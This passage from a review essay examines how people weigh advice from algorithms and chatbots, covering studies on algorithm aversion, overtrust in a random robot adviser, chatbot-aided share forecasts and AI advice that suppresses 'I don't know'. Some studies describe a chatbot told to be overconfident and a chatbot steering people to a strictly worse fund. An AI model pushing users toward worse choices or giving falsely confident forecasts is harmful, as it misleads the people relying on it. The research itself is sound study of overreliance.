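The students may not have been as irrational as this suggests. The flips were plainly random, but the students did not know where the predictions came from. A student might have started with a 5% suspicion that a trick made the envelopes always right. A guesser gets four flips right one time in 16, so after four correct predictions that student should put the chance of a trick at about 46%. The next prediction is then worth 10 tokens to anyone who plans to bet more than about 22. In the Singapore group, students who had seen four correct predictions mostly said they bought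 the next one because of the past record, not because they suspected a trick, though they did not explain how the record came about.

In *When Transparency Fails*, Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024) report a preregistered experiment with 750 students in Singapore. They repeated the original design with one group and showed another group a diagram of how they had distributed the predictions. The first group replicated the original pattern, with 22% buying a prediction after two correct ones, 27% after three and 36% after four. Three correct predictions increased buying by 18 percentage points in that group and had no detectable effect in the group that saw the diagram.

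For two other groups, Powdthavee and colleagues turned the fee into a donation to the charity CARE International. After four correct predictions, 90% of the students who had not seen the diagram donated, as did 45% of those who had. These percentages are rough because only 44 students across all four groups saw four correct predictions. Some students donated simply because they wanted to give, but even in the informed group, a streak of three correct predictions raised the share who donated by about 24 percentage points. Again, participants who paid or donated placed larger bets, by 27% to 40%.

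Powdthavee and colleagues describe an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which people who delegated bets on computer-generated coin flips preferred "experts" with a record of success, even though the experts chose at random. They also cite evidence that players of a Chinese lottery paid commission to copy the numbers of previous winners.

Such streaks also occur by chance when a forecaster has many clients. If users ask a chatbot about unrelated shares and it guesses whether each will rise or fall, its first four predictions will come true for about one user in 16, who will not see how it did for the other 15.

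### Seeing an outcome as knowable

The students in the coin-flip experiment knew the outcome was random. With basketball or share prices, people disagree about how much anyone could know. Among people judging the same games, those who see the outcomes as more knowable also tend to give more extreme probabilities.

Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 150 college basketball fans to estimate the chance that a given team would win each of 28 games in the 2015 national tournament. The fans all saw the teams' official rankings, so they had much the same evidence about which side was stronger. They also rated how knowable the results were on a seven-point scale. For each extra point on that scale, their probabilities were 3.7 percentage points further from 50%. In the quarter of responses that rated the games most knowable, 16% of the forecasts were 0% or 100%, compared with none in the quarter that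 rated them least knowable.

They describe this as a difference in how people turn evidence into odds. If A and B are the perceived strengths of two teams, and p is the stated probability that the first will win, then

p / (1 − p) = (A / B)^k

The exponent k measures how much a person responds to a difference in strength. If one team seems twice as strong as the other, a person with a k of 1 gives it a 67% chance of winning, and a person with a k of 2 gives it 80%. In the study of twelve domains described earlier, k was higher where the answer seemed more knowable.

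A mild prompt could make people's probability estimates more extreme. In another study, 100 students spent 168 trials predicting whether an X or an O would appear next. Half were told to work out the pattern and half to guess a random sequence. Both groups then estimated the probability that one of two cities would be warmer on a future date. The pattern seekers had a k, a measure of how extreme their estimates were, of 1.44, compared with 0.97 for the guessers. For a city that seemed twice as "warm" as the other, they would have given probabilities of about 73% and 66% respectively. The evidence on why this happened is weaker, because the pattern seekers did not rate the weather as significantly more knowable.

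None of these studies included an adviser, but they suggest how advice could make people too confident without giving them any information about the outcome. A reply that explains a share's prospects through earnings and interest rates can prompt the reader to look for a pattern, and she may then draw a more extreme conclusion from evidence she already had.

### Detail and precision

An explanation can also make an outcome seem more likely by making it easier to imagine. A scenario with two events can't be more probable than either event alone, but people often judge it to be. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a test with 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated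 the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion followed by a suspension. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason to expect a suspension, but they failed to allow for the chance that the invasion wouldn't happen.

People can easily make the same error with a share forecast. Each added step makes the forecast more coherent but less likely to come true in full. Suppose a chatbot predicts that demand will grow, that profits will beat expectations and that the price will therefore rise to $112. If the first event has a 70% chance, the second a 70% chance given the first, and the third a 70% chance given both, the chance that all three happen is 34%.

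Exact numbers can have a similar effect. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, in *Show Me the Numbers* (2014), found that people take precise estimates as a sign of confidence. An adviser who forecasts $112.40 may therefore seem surer than one who forecasts "a little over $110", even if both made the same rough calculation. Advisers can counter this impression by giving a range, an approach that Gaertig and Simmons tested.

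### From human advisers to chatbots

Although these experiments concern human advisers, they resemble chatbot use in some ways. In 111 of the 129 samples used to calculate the average weight of 0.39, participants dealt with the adviser through a computer, and the advice was usually just a number. Price and Stone used fictional advisers, as did Sah and colleagues. Because Sah and colleagues assigned confidence at random, they could show that confidence itself changed what people did, at least when it was expressed as a percentage. Chatbots often convey confidence through fluent prose instead, and these experiments don't establish whether people respond to that in the same way.

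The tendency to underweight advice may apply less to advice from chatbots. One common explanation for it is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but see only the adviser's conclusion. A chatbot gives its reasons at length, and when an investor asks about a share price, it may well offer more reasons than the investor has and express them better. If the explanation is right, much of the underweighting should disappear, whether or not the reasons help to predict the price.

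It is also unclear how far social motives apply to AI advice. A person may accept a colleague's poor advice to avoid giving offence, but has less reason to worry about offending a chatbot. People can still use a chatbot to share the blame for a decision, which Powdthavee and Riyanto suggest as one reason for buying predictions of coin flips. In their experiment, the predictions came in envelopes without reasons or stated confidence, and nobody told the students who or what had made them. Some students still paid for a fifth prediction after the first four had been correct by chance.

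## Experiments with statistical models and supposed AI predictors

Experiments with machine advisers seem to contradict one another. In some, people reject a statistical model that forecasts better than they do, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In others, people give the same advice more weight when they think an algorithm produced it (algorithm appreciation), or follow a machine whose advice is random. An investor who asks a chatbot about a share price could react either way, so it matters which conditions produce each result.

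### Abandoning a model after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of how people choose between a statistical model and a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people read details from past business students' applications and forecast each student's percentile rank in the class. A model made its own forecasts from the same information. Depending on their group, participants saw how accurate the model had been on 15 students, how accurate they had been themselves, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students would determine a bonus.

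In all four studies that varied what people saw, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model's record and a human's saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen neither record and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

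Neither the model nor the participants in that study could forecast individual students well. The model was off by about 23 percentiles on average and the participants by about 27, while guessing the 50th percentile every time would give an average error of about 25. The model came within five percentiles of the truth only about 18% of the time, so someone who watched it forecast 15 students would typically have seen it miss by more than that about 12 times.

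People also abandoned a model on a much more predictable task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. The model's forecasts correlated with the true ranks at 0.92, and its errors were about half as large as the participants'. People can therefore turn against a model even when the outcome is predictable, but when chance affects the outcome, even a good model is certain to make errors they can see. *Human judgment*, a chapter on forecasting, makes this point about time series, where noise causes both people and algorithms to miss. In the earlier share example, a competent forecast typically misses by nearly $10, so an investor who drops a model for missing by $8 last month has learned almost nothing about its skill.

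### Why chance makes a riskier forecaster attractive

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, argue that unpredictability itself turns people against algorithms. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, they found that each further unit of error bothers people less than the one before, which they call diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error. In an example from the business school Chicago Booth, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between errors of 10 and 12.

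Suppose that people's dissatisfaction with a forecast grows with the square root of its error. Suppose also that an algorithm always misses a price by the same amount, while a human forecaster is sometimes exactly right and sometimes far off.

| Question | Forecaster | Errors | Average error | Average displeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly predictable | Algorithm | Always $1 | $1.00 | 1.0 |
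| Fairly predictable | Human | None 40% of the time, otherwise $4 | $2.40 | 1.2 |
| Unpredictable | Algorithm | Always $9 | $9.00 | 3.0 |
| Unpredictable | Human | None 40% of the time, otherwise $16 | $9.60 | 2.4 |

The algorithm has the smaller average error on both questions. A person with these feelings prefers it on the predictable question but prefers the human on the unpredictable one, because the human is sometimes exactly right and a miss of $16 feels only a little worse than a miss of $9.

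In Dietvorst and Bharti's experiments, some participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. They chose their own more often as the outcome became more uncertain. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect. A dislike of machines can't fully explain this, because participants choosing between two models with the same average performance also preferred the one with the better chance of a near-perfect forecast. In one experiment they paid more for that model, although their expected earnings were the same.

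On an unpredictable question, however, no forecaster has a good chance of a near-perfect answer. In the share example, if chance plays no part, the chatbot's estimate falls within $1 of the price 68% of the time and the investor's 38%. With a chance variance of 95, both figures drop to about 8%. The chatbot then has almost no advantage in giving near-perfect answers, which are what people care about, so a little misplaced faith in a hunch can lead them to choose the worse forecaster. The mistake does little harm on any one forecast, but the harm adds up for a business that makes thousands of them.

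People's wish to be exactly right also affects which number they want to hear. In *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, Dietvorst (2025) reports 16 studies in which people tended to predict the most likely outcome instead of the average. He illustrates the difference with a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with an average of 3.2 and a most common result of 5. Predicting 3.2 minimises the average squared error but can never be exactly right.

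This preference could work in a chatbot's favour. Its forecast of $112 looks as if it might be exactly right, unlike one from a model with a stated typical error of $10. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that people might think a machine-learning algorithm has a better chance of being nearly perfect than a fixed algorithm with the same record, because the machine-learning one can improve, but he had not tested the idea.

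### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) ran judge-advisor experiments in which all participants received the same numerical advice, and only its label varied between "people" and "algorithm". Both labels were truthful because the advice was an average of earlier participants' answers.

| Task | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "people" |
|---|---|---|
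| A person's weight, from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A song's place in the coming music chart | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much one stranger would like another | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the last experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

These weights don't show that people overweighted the algorithm. An average of many estimates is usually much more accurate than one person's guess, so participants should have moved more than halfway towards it, but they didn't under either label. Professionals who forecast regularly gave algorithmic advice even less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered.

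The label also affected participants' confidence. In the photograph task, they gave the chance that their estimate was within ten pounds of the truth. This figure rose from 71% to 80% when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and from 71% to 75% when it was labelled as coming from other people. Some increase was reasonable because the advice was only one pound off, but the difference between the groups came entirely from the label.

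### Deferring to random advice

Robot experiments at the University of California, Merced, give clearer evidence of overweighting because the advice was worthless. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had and how sure they were, learned the robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said at the start that it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed with participants at random. They never learned whether they had been right.

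When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67% of the time in an online experiment with 423. UC Merced (2024), in *Study*, reported that about two thirds of people changed their minds, but the 58% and 67% figures are shares of decisions, not people. When the robot disagreed, participants' accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed their answer 65% of the time when the machine gave its verdict only in a text box, compared with 68% for an animated humanoid.

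Participants deferred to the robot in some cases and became overconfident in others. Those who gave in adopted the robot's answer completely, but their average confidence hardly changed, from 49% to 48% in the laboratory and from 50% to 54% online. Those who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 percentage points more confident in both experiments, although the agreement was random and gave no evidence that they were right. Measuring only changed answers would have missed this increase in confidence.

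Twelve trials gave participants little chance to realise that a robot that disagreed with them half the time was faulty, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have. Suppose a participant is right 72% of the time and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, she should expect the robot to be right about 61% of the time and switch to its answer. A robot that good would disagree with her at least six times in twelve trials about a quarter of the time, so six disagreements would not show that a robot was answering at random. The participants' mistake was to presume that the robot was competent. In the online experiment, they rated its ability at this task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

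Similar presumptions affect other judgments. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to detect lies in transcripts from a game show. Those who were given a poor AI adviser, without being told how good it was, did worse than they would have alone, partly because they expected too much of AI. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or AI-generated and gave them guidance that was right only half the time. When the guidance was labelled as AI, participants with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart. The researchers found no such pattern when the guidance was labelled as human.

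People don't assume that machines are good at everything. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, many participants doubted that a robot could give moral advice, and none who received its advice described following it blindly.

All these tasks were hard, but their outcomes were predictable. The symbol had been on the screen moments earlier, and a robot with a good camera could have recorded it.

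### Following AI advice about another person's choice

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, came closer to an unpredictable outcome by studying advice about what another person would do. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023), an earlier paper by the same team, describes the game. One player either keeps a sum of money or hands all of it to a randomly assigned partner. Money handed over triples, and the partner either keeps everything or returns half. A player who hands over $10 therefore gets back $15 or nothing, and comes out ahead on average only if the partner returns the money more than two thirds of the time.

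In one round of an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, the player receives a recommendation based on the partner's past decisions. The researchers say it comes from either a human expert or an AI language model. The partner's record provides a base rate but doesn't determine the next decision. The researchers found that knowing the advice came from AI was enough to make people follow it against both the available evidence and their own assessment. This often reduced efficiency and harmed other people.

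Since no answer was certain in advance, the team treated following counterintuitive advice as a sign of overtrust, which avoids judging people by luck. Such advice can still be right if the adviser knows more, but players received advice only once and had no track record to justify believing that the adviser knew more.

A small follow-up, the bachelor's thesis *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), did not find the preference for AI. Its 71 participants, mostly psychology students, played a simplified version of the game and followed advice about equally often whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from another participant. This is only weak evidence against the original result, because Voorter had calculated that the study needed 104 participants, and because the human adviser was a fellow player instead of an expert.

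### Presuming that AI can predict one's own choice

People may credit AI with predictive power even when they see no prediction. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this in four studies with 1,305 participants, using a version of Newcomb's paradox. Participants chose to take either Box B alone or both Box A and Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Participants knew that the contents were already fixed, but not what the AI had predicted.

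Taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking only Box B, whatever Box B contains. Yet in the largest study, 42% to 45% of participants in the AI groups took only Box B, compared with 15% when a random device had filled it. The supposed AI made no real predictions. Across the first two studies, AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar (the share of people who did so divided by the share who didn't) by 3.39, enough to raise a share of 20% to about 46%.

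Naito and Shirado point out that giving up the dollar can be rational for someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, if they think the AI is accurate enough. If the AI is right with probability a about either choice, taking only Box B has an expected value of 3a dollars and taking both has an expected value of 1 + 3(1 − a). The two are equal when a is two thirds. Participants in the AI groups put its accuracy at 62% to 63% on average, a generous guess given that they had no information about it. At that accuracy, Box B alone is worth about $1.87 and both boxes about $2.13. Some participants must have thought the AI was more accurate than that, but those who took only Box B did not give significantly higher estimates than those who took both. Belief in the AI's accuracy therefore explains only part of the behaviour.

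Human predictors had at least as strong an effect in another study, in which 303 people considered everyday versions of the choice. In one version, a company has already decided whether to offer a candidate a job, based on a prediction of whether the candidate will interview elsewhere, and the candidate must decide whether to decline another interview. Across three scenarios, participants gave up the extra benefit in 10.6% of cases when nobody had made a prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one and 36.6% when a human expert had. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that people respond to presumed expertise in prediction, whether a machine's or a person's.

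A fixed prediction can also look more accurate over time because people adapt to it. In a study with five rounds, one group faced an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes, so anyone who took only Box B got nothing. Fewer people took only Box B as the rounds went on, which made the prediction right more often. In the last round, 30.6% still took only Box B, twice the proportion in the earlier random condition. This effect can occur when a forecast is about what someone will do, but a share price doesn't respond to one investor in this way.

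Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, asked whether belief in AI predictions resembles belief in astrology. Their 238 participants played an investment game and read invented predictions about their own investing, supposedly from an AI, an astrological reading and a personality test. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the astrological predictions 0.66 points less valid than the AI's, and the personality-based ones about as valid as the AI's. People who believed one source more also tended to believe the others more. With other traits held constant, each extra point for astrology was associated with about 0.31 more points for AI.

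This correlation doesn't show that superstition causes trust in AI. Some people may rate everything highly, or may find all three predictions believable because they match what they already think of themselves. The design could also have produced some of the correlation. Lee and colleagues randomly gave half the participants favourable predictions and half unfavourable ones, and the unfavourable ones scored 1.19 points lower for validity, whatever their source. That would make the three ratings rise and fall together, and favourability is not among the controls listed for that analysis. The results do show that people can believe in both AI and astrology, and that they can find an invented forecast about themselves convincing. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether anyone would have acted on the predictions.

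### What separates rejection from deference

Visible errors explain much of the conflict. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 studies of algorithm aversion, participants who had seen neither the model's record nor the human's chose the model more often. Most experiments that found deference gave people no chance to see the machine fail. In *Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice*, a study of rock-paper-scissors, players underused an algorithm's recommendations after early errors and relied on them more after early successes. Similarly, students paid for coin-flip predictions after a lucky streak. An investor consulting a chatbot for the first time hasn't seen it make any errors and won't see one for a month.

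The form of the forecast may matter too. A prediction that the price will be $112 will almost certainly miss, and the investor can see by how much, while a prediction that it will rise is exactly right 55% of the time in the earlier example. If people care mostly about being right, a chatbot could keep their trust longer by predicting whether the price will rise or fall than by predicting the price itself, even if both forecasts use the same information.

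People are also more likely to reject an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgment. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of another person's. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, though seeing its errors put them off in both cases. The way researchers measure reliance adds to the apparent conflict between findings of appreciation and aversion. Someone who wants to give an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 shows appreciation if the typical weight on human advice is 0.30. If she must choose one forecast, she may well choose her own, which looks like aversion.

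Comparisons with human experts give mixed results. *Human judgment* reports that Önkal and colleagues (2009) found people discounted a forecast more when it came from a statistical model than from a human. The human expert also had more influence than the AI in Naito and Shirado's scenarios. But according to Voorter, Klingbeil and colleagues' participants preferred ChatGPT's advice even to an expert's. People may expect different abilities from a "statistical model" than from "ChatGPT", so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

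People can defer to advice that comes without an explanation. The robots gave opinions without explaining them, and Logg and colleagues' participants saw only a number. In one of Naito and Shirado's experiments, a chatbot asked participants about themselves for eight turns and then claimed to know what they would do, but this did not make them more likely to give up the dollar. Explanations may still increase deference. *Overtrust in Algorithms* cites several studies in which they led people to accept wrong suggestions, and chatbots explain nearly everything they say.

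Whether people defer may also depend on the kind of uncertainty. When Dietvorst and Bharti made outcomes more random, people turned away from the algorithm. In the robot experiments, participants were unsure because they had missed or forgotten something, and the less sure they were, the more they deferred. Those who reversed their answers in the laboratory had started out 49% confident on average, compared with 66% for those who held firm. It makes sense to consult a machine about a missed fact, but not about the result of a random draw. This explanation doesn't fit every result, since people also gave extra weight to algorithms when predicting song charts and followed AI advice about a partner's next move, though they may have thought that a good enough system could predict those outcomes.

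## Experiments with chatbot advice

Two experiments on forecasting real events with a chatbot's help found opposite effects on accuracy. In one, executives predicting Nvidia's share price did worse after consulting ChatGPT. In the other, people predicting six different quantities did better with an AI assistant, even when its designers had told it to be overconfident. The experiments involved different kinds of uncertainty, and only the Nvidia one included any measure resembling confidence.

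### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

*Research* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports the Nvidia experiment, which involved about 300 managers and executives. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the procedure. Participants saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price, which had risen a great deal, and each privately forecast the price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups without AI or to consult ChatGPT without talking to their peers. Everyone then made a second forecast.

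The two groups began with similar expectations. The ChatGPT users then raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, and the discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion groups' revisions had improved their accuracy.

This is weak evidence that ChatGPT makes forecasts worse. The roughly 300 forecasts were all for the same share, so they were tested against little more than one outcome, and recruiting thousands more executives would not have changed that. If the price had ended well above the first forecasts, the same revisions would have made the ChatGPT users more accurate and the discussion groups less accurate. In the earlier share example, chance typically moves a $100 share by nearly $10 in a month, more than the $7.31 difference between the two groups' average revisions.

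*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) gives better reason to think that ChatGPT's advice was too optimistic. The researchers had language models forecast short-term returns from past returns and price charts. The returns of individual shares tend to reverse, but the models predicted that trends would continue. Their forecasts were too optimistic overall, and their ranges were too narrow. A model with these biases would probably forecast too high a price for a share that had just risen steeply, whatever happened to Nvidia that month. Parra-Moyano and colleagues also suggest that the executives deferred to ChatGPT's detailed answers, and that people in the discussion groups moderated their views to avoid looking naive. Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

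After consulting ChatGPT, participants were more likely to give a share price forecast with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. After talking to peers, they were less likely to do so. The ChatGPT model had no live market data, and nobody can forecast a share price to the cent, so the added precision was unjustified regardless of where the price ended.

Decimals are an indirect measure of confidence, though. If an executive copied ChatGPT's prediction of $131.50, her forecast became more precise whether or not she felt surer. Asking for a range or a probability would have shown whether she did. The average revision also doesn't show how much weight the executives gave the advice. A rise of $5.11 is a weight of about 0.25 if ChatGPT's forecasts were about $20 above theirs, but close to 1 if they were about $5 above.

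### Forecasts that improved with a chatbot

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast six quantities in November 2023, about five weeks before the answers were known. These were a US transport share index, the dollar-rouble exchange rate, the bitcoin network's hash rate (a measure of its computing power), and the numbers of commercial flights, AI papers and migrants arriving in Europe by sea.

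Every participant had to exchange at least one message with a chatbot and could then use it as much as they liked. Two groups used GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. One group's chatbot had instructions to forecast carefully, starting from base rates and often giving a range, while the other's had instructions to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The third group used a much weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

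The table gives the average error in each group. Schoenegger and colleagues divided each error by the standard deviation of the third group's errors on that question, to make errors comparable across questions.

| Chatbot | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the hash rate | Error of the group's median forecast, without the hash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
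| Careful assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, errors were 24% lower with the careful assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident one than with the weak model. The difference between these two reductions was not significant, even though the careful assistant's forecasts were closer on every question when the researchers asked both assistants directly. The overconfident assistant's forecasts missed by between 13% and 471%.

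The hash-rate question explains much of the puzzle. Some participants seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of bitcoin, which is a far smaller number. Users of the overconfident assistant typically gave much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs to be replicated.

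Without the hash-rate question, people with the overconfident assistant made better individual forecasts on average than those with the weak model, but the median of their forecasts was almost twice as far off (last column). If an assistant pushes everyone in the same direction, their errors no longer cancel out. But with the hash-rate question included, the overconfident assistant's group had the best median forecasts, so the experiment doesn't settle whether chatbots harm collective accuracy.

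### Why the two results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. The executives had already seen Nvidia's recent price, which is the most useful information for predicting its price a month later. Few people know even roughly how many commercial flights operate worldwide in a day or how many AI papers appear in a month. A chatbot can supply a plausible figure, and even one that is 50% too high helps someone who would otherwise have been wrong by a factor of ten.

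Advice can't remove error that comes from chance. A fall of about a quarter therefore suggests that at least a quarter of the third group's error came from missing knowledge. In the share example, chance limited the reduction in expected squared error to about 3%. Most of the improvement that Schoenegger and colleagues found probably came from reducing epistemic uncertainty, although their questions were about the future.

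The two questions about market prices, which are closest to the Nvidia forecast, gave mixed results. On the transport index, the average error was 0.89 with the weak model, 0.66 with the careful assistant and 0.41 with the overconfident one. On the rouble, the figures were 0.67, 0.54 and 0.78. The overconfident assistant's users had the smallest average error on the index but the largest on the rouble, so a researcher who had asked only one of these questions would have judged that assistant good or bad depending on which one they chose.

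The comparison groups also differ. Parra-Moyano and colleagues compared each executive's second forecast with the first, and executives who used ChatGPT with those who talked to peers. Schoenegger and colleagues had no group without AI. They gave the third group a weak chatbot so that everyone would engage similarly with the task. They acknowledge that their assistants could have been worse than no chatbot, though they think this unlikely. An assistant can easily be both more useful than a weak model that refuses to forecast and less useful than a discussion with colleagues.

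Schoenegger and colleagues asked participants for single-number forecasts, but didn't ask them to make a forecast before they saw the advice or to rate their confidence. The results therefore can't show how much weight people gave the advice or whether it made them overconfident. Newer models forecast better than GPT-4 Turbo, the model in the study, so their advice deserves more weight.

### Following investment advice

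*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people chose between two virtual index funds. Nobody could predict the returns, but one fund was strictly better than the other, so choosing the worse one was a mistake however the market moved. The share of people choosing the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse fund.

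The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants believed a bank had provided it and knew the bank had an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but they were significantly less effective.

People moved much less toward the advice in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios. Investors chose a portfolio, received a recommendation and could then revise their choice. Many believed that their own portfolio beat the recommended one on both of the researchers' criteria, and they were almost always wrong. These investors closed about 14% of the distance between their portfolio and the recommendation, compared with about 26% among the rest. Both figures are below the average for human advisers, which is 39% (a weight on advice of 0.39).

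People therefore don't always defer to AI advice on money. The pension investors had already chosen a portfolio, so they had a view to defend, and they could adopt part of the recommendation. Greubel and colleagues' participants had to pick one of two funds while a chatbot argued for one of them. Either difference could have affected how much people deferred, as could the way the chatbot made its case.

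### Giving up "I don't know"

People can reasonably say they don't know what a share price will be in a month, but a fluent AI answer may make them less willing to say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this idea in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, using questions with definite answers. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got these details wrong almost every time.

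In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In the second, which used stored wrong answers so that technical failures couldn't affect the result, the rates were 44% and 3%.

Across the groups with no money at stake, participants answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. The number of correct answers would not have fallen if the AI's answers had only replaced "I don't know". People with access to the AI must therefore have missed at least about two thirds of the questions they would have got right on their own.

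Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence in one experiment, with 812 participants. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. When participants earned money for correct answers and lost it for wrong ones, the averages were 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. Participants were not asked for a probability, so their confidence can be compared only roughly with their accuracy. Without AI or money at stake, they were right 28% of the time, close to their average confidence, but with AI they were right 10% of the time.

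The payments helped only a little. Participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants with access to the AI consulted it less often when money was at stake, on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. They still declined to answer only about 2% of the time, although they could have avoided any loss by declining every question. On those figures, the average participant with AI lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for one without it.

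Marcoccia and colleagues then reminded people of the payments before every question. The share who declined rose from 2% to 8% among those who could consult the AI, but was still far below the 41% among those who couldn't. The pattern was similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants' reliance on the AI can't be sensible delegation, because its advice was nearly always wrong. But participants had no reason to suspect that the researchers had chosen questions it would get wrong. In the researchers' own tests, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the questions correctly, except for the hardest one. Someone used to such models could reasonably trust one on a question about a film. The experiments show strong overreliance, but they don't show that people gave the AI more weight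 than its usual accuracy justifies.

That excuse is weaker for a share price, since no model has a record of reliably predicting share prices a month ahead. An investor can also see why she should be unsure without knowing anything about the model. Someone who declines a question about a film lacks a fact that the chatbot's answer appears to supply, whereas someone who declines to forecast a price because it depends on future news still has that reason after the chatbot answers. She may therefore resist the chatbot's advice better than Marcoccia and colleagues' participants did. But an investor who sees the market as knowable may treat the forecast just as she would treat an answer about the colour of the turtle.

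### Confidence people attribute to AI

People who treat confidence as a sign of knowledge must first judge how confident the adviser is, and they appear to rate machines' confidence generously. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments in which participants watched another agent make choices and rated how confident it seemed. In the first, the agent had to say which of two grainy images contained a faint pattern. Participants believed they were watching a person in some rounds and a robot in others, but the same rules generated the behaviour of both.

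On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46. When the responses were faster and more uniform, the ratings were 64 and 52. The difference remained when Colombatto and Fleming called the machine a computer algorithm and when the task was to compare the populations of two countries. They found no significant difference when the task was to recognise emotions. In another experiment, people were more willing to accept advice from the algorithm than from the person.

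People's earlier beliefs about accuracy explain at least part of this. In the last experiment, participants watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both algorithms were then right 65% of the time, but participants no longer learned which choices were correct. They still attributed more confidence to the algorithm that had done better before. Similarly, people could attribute more confidence to a chatbot's answers about share prices if it has been right about geography and cooking.

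Speed may add to the effect. Participants thought agents were more confident when they responded quickly. Speed is a useful clue with people, who tend to hesitate when they are unsure, but a chatbot can start answering a question about next month's price as quickly as one about a capital city. However, the agents in these experiments were not chatbots, and they never explained or stated their confidence. The gap between robot and person was largest at the start and shrank as participants watched more choices.

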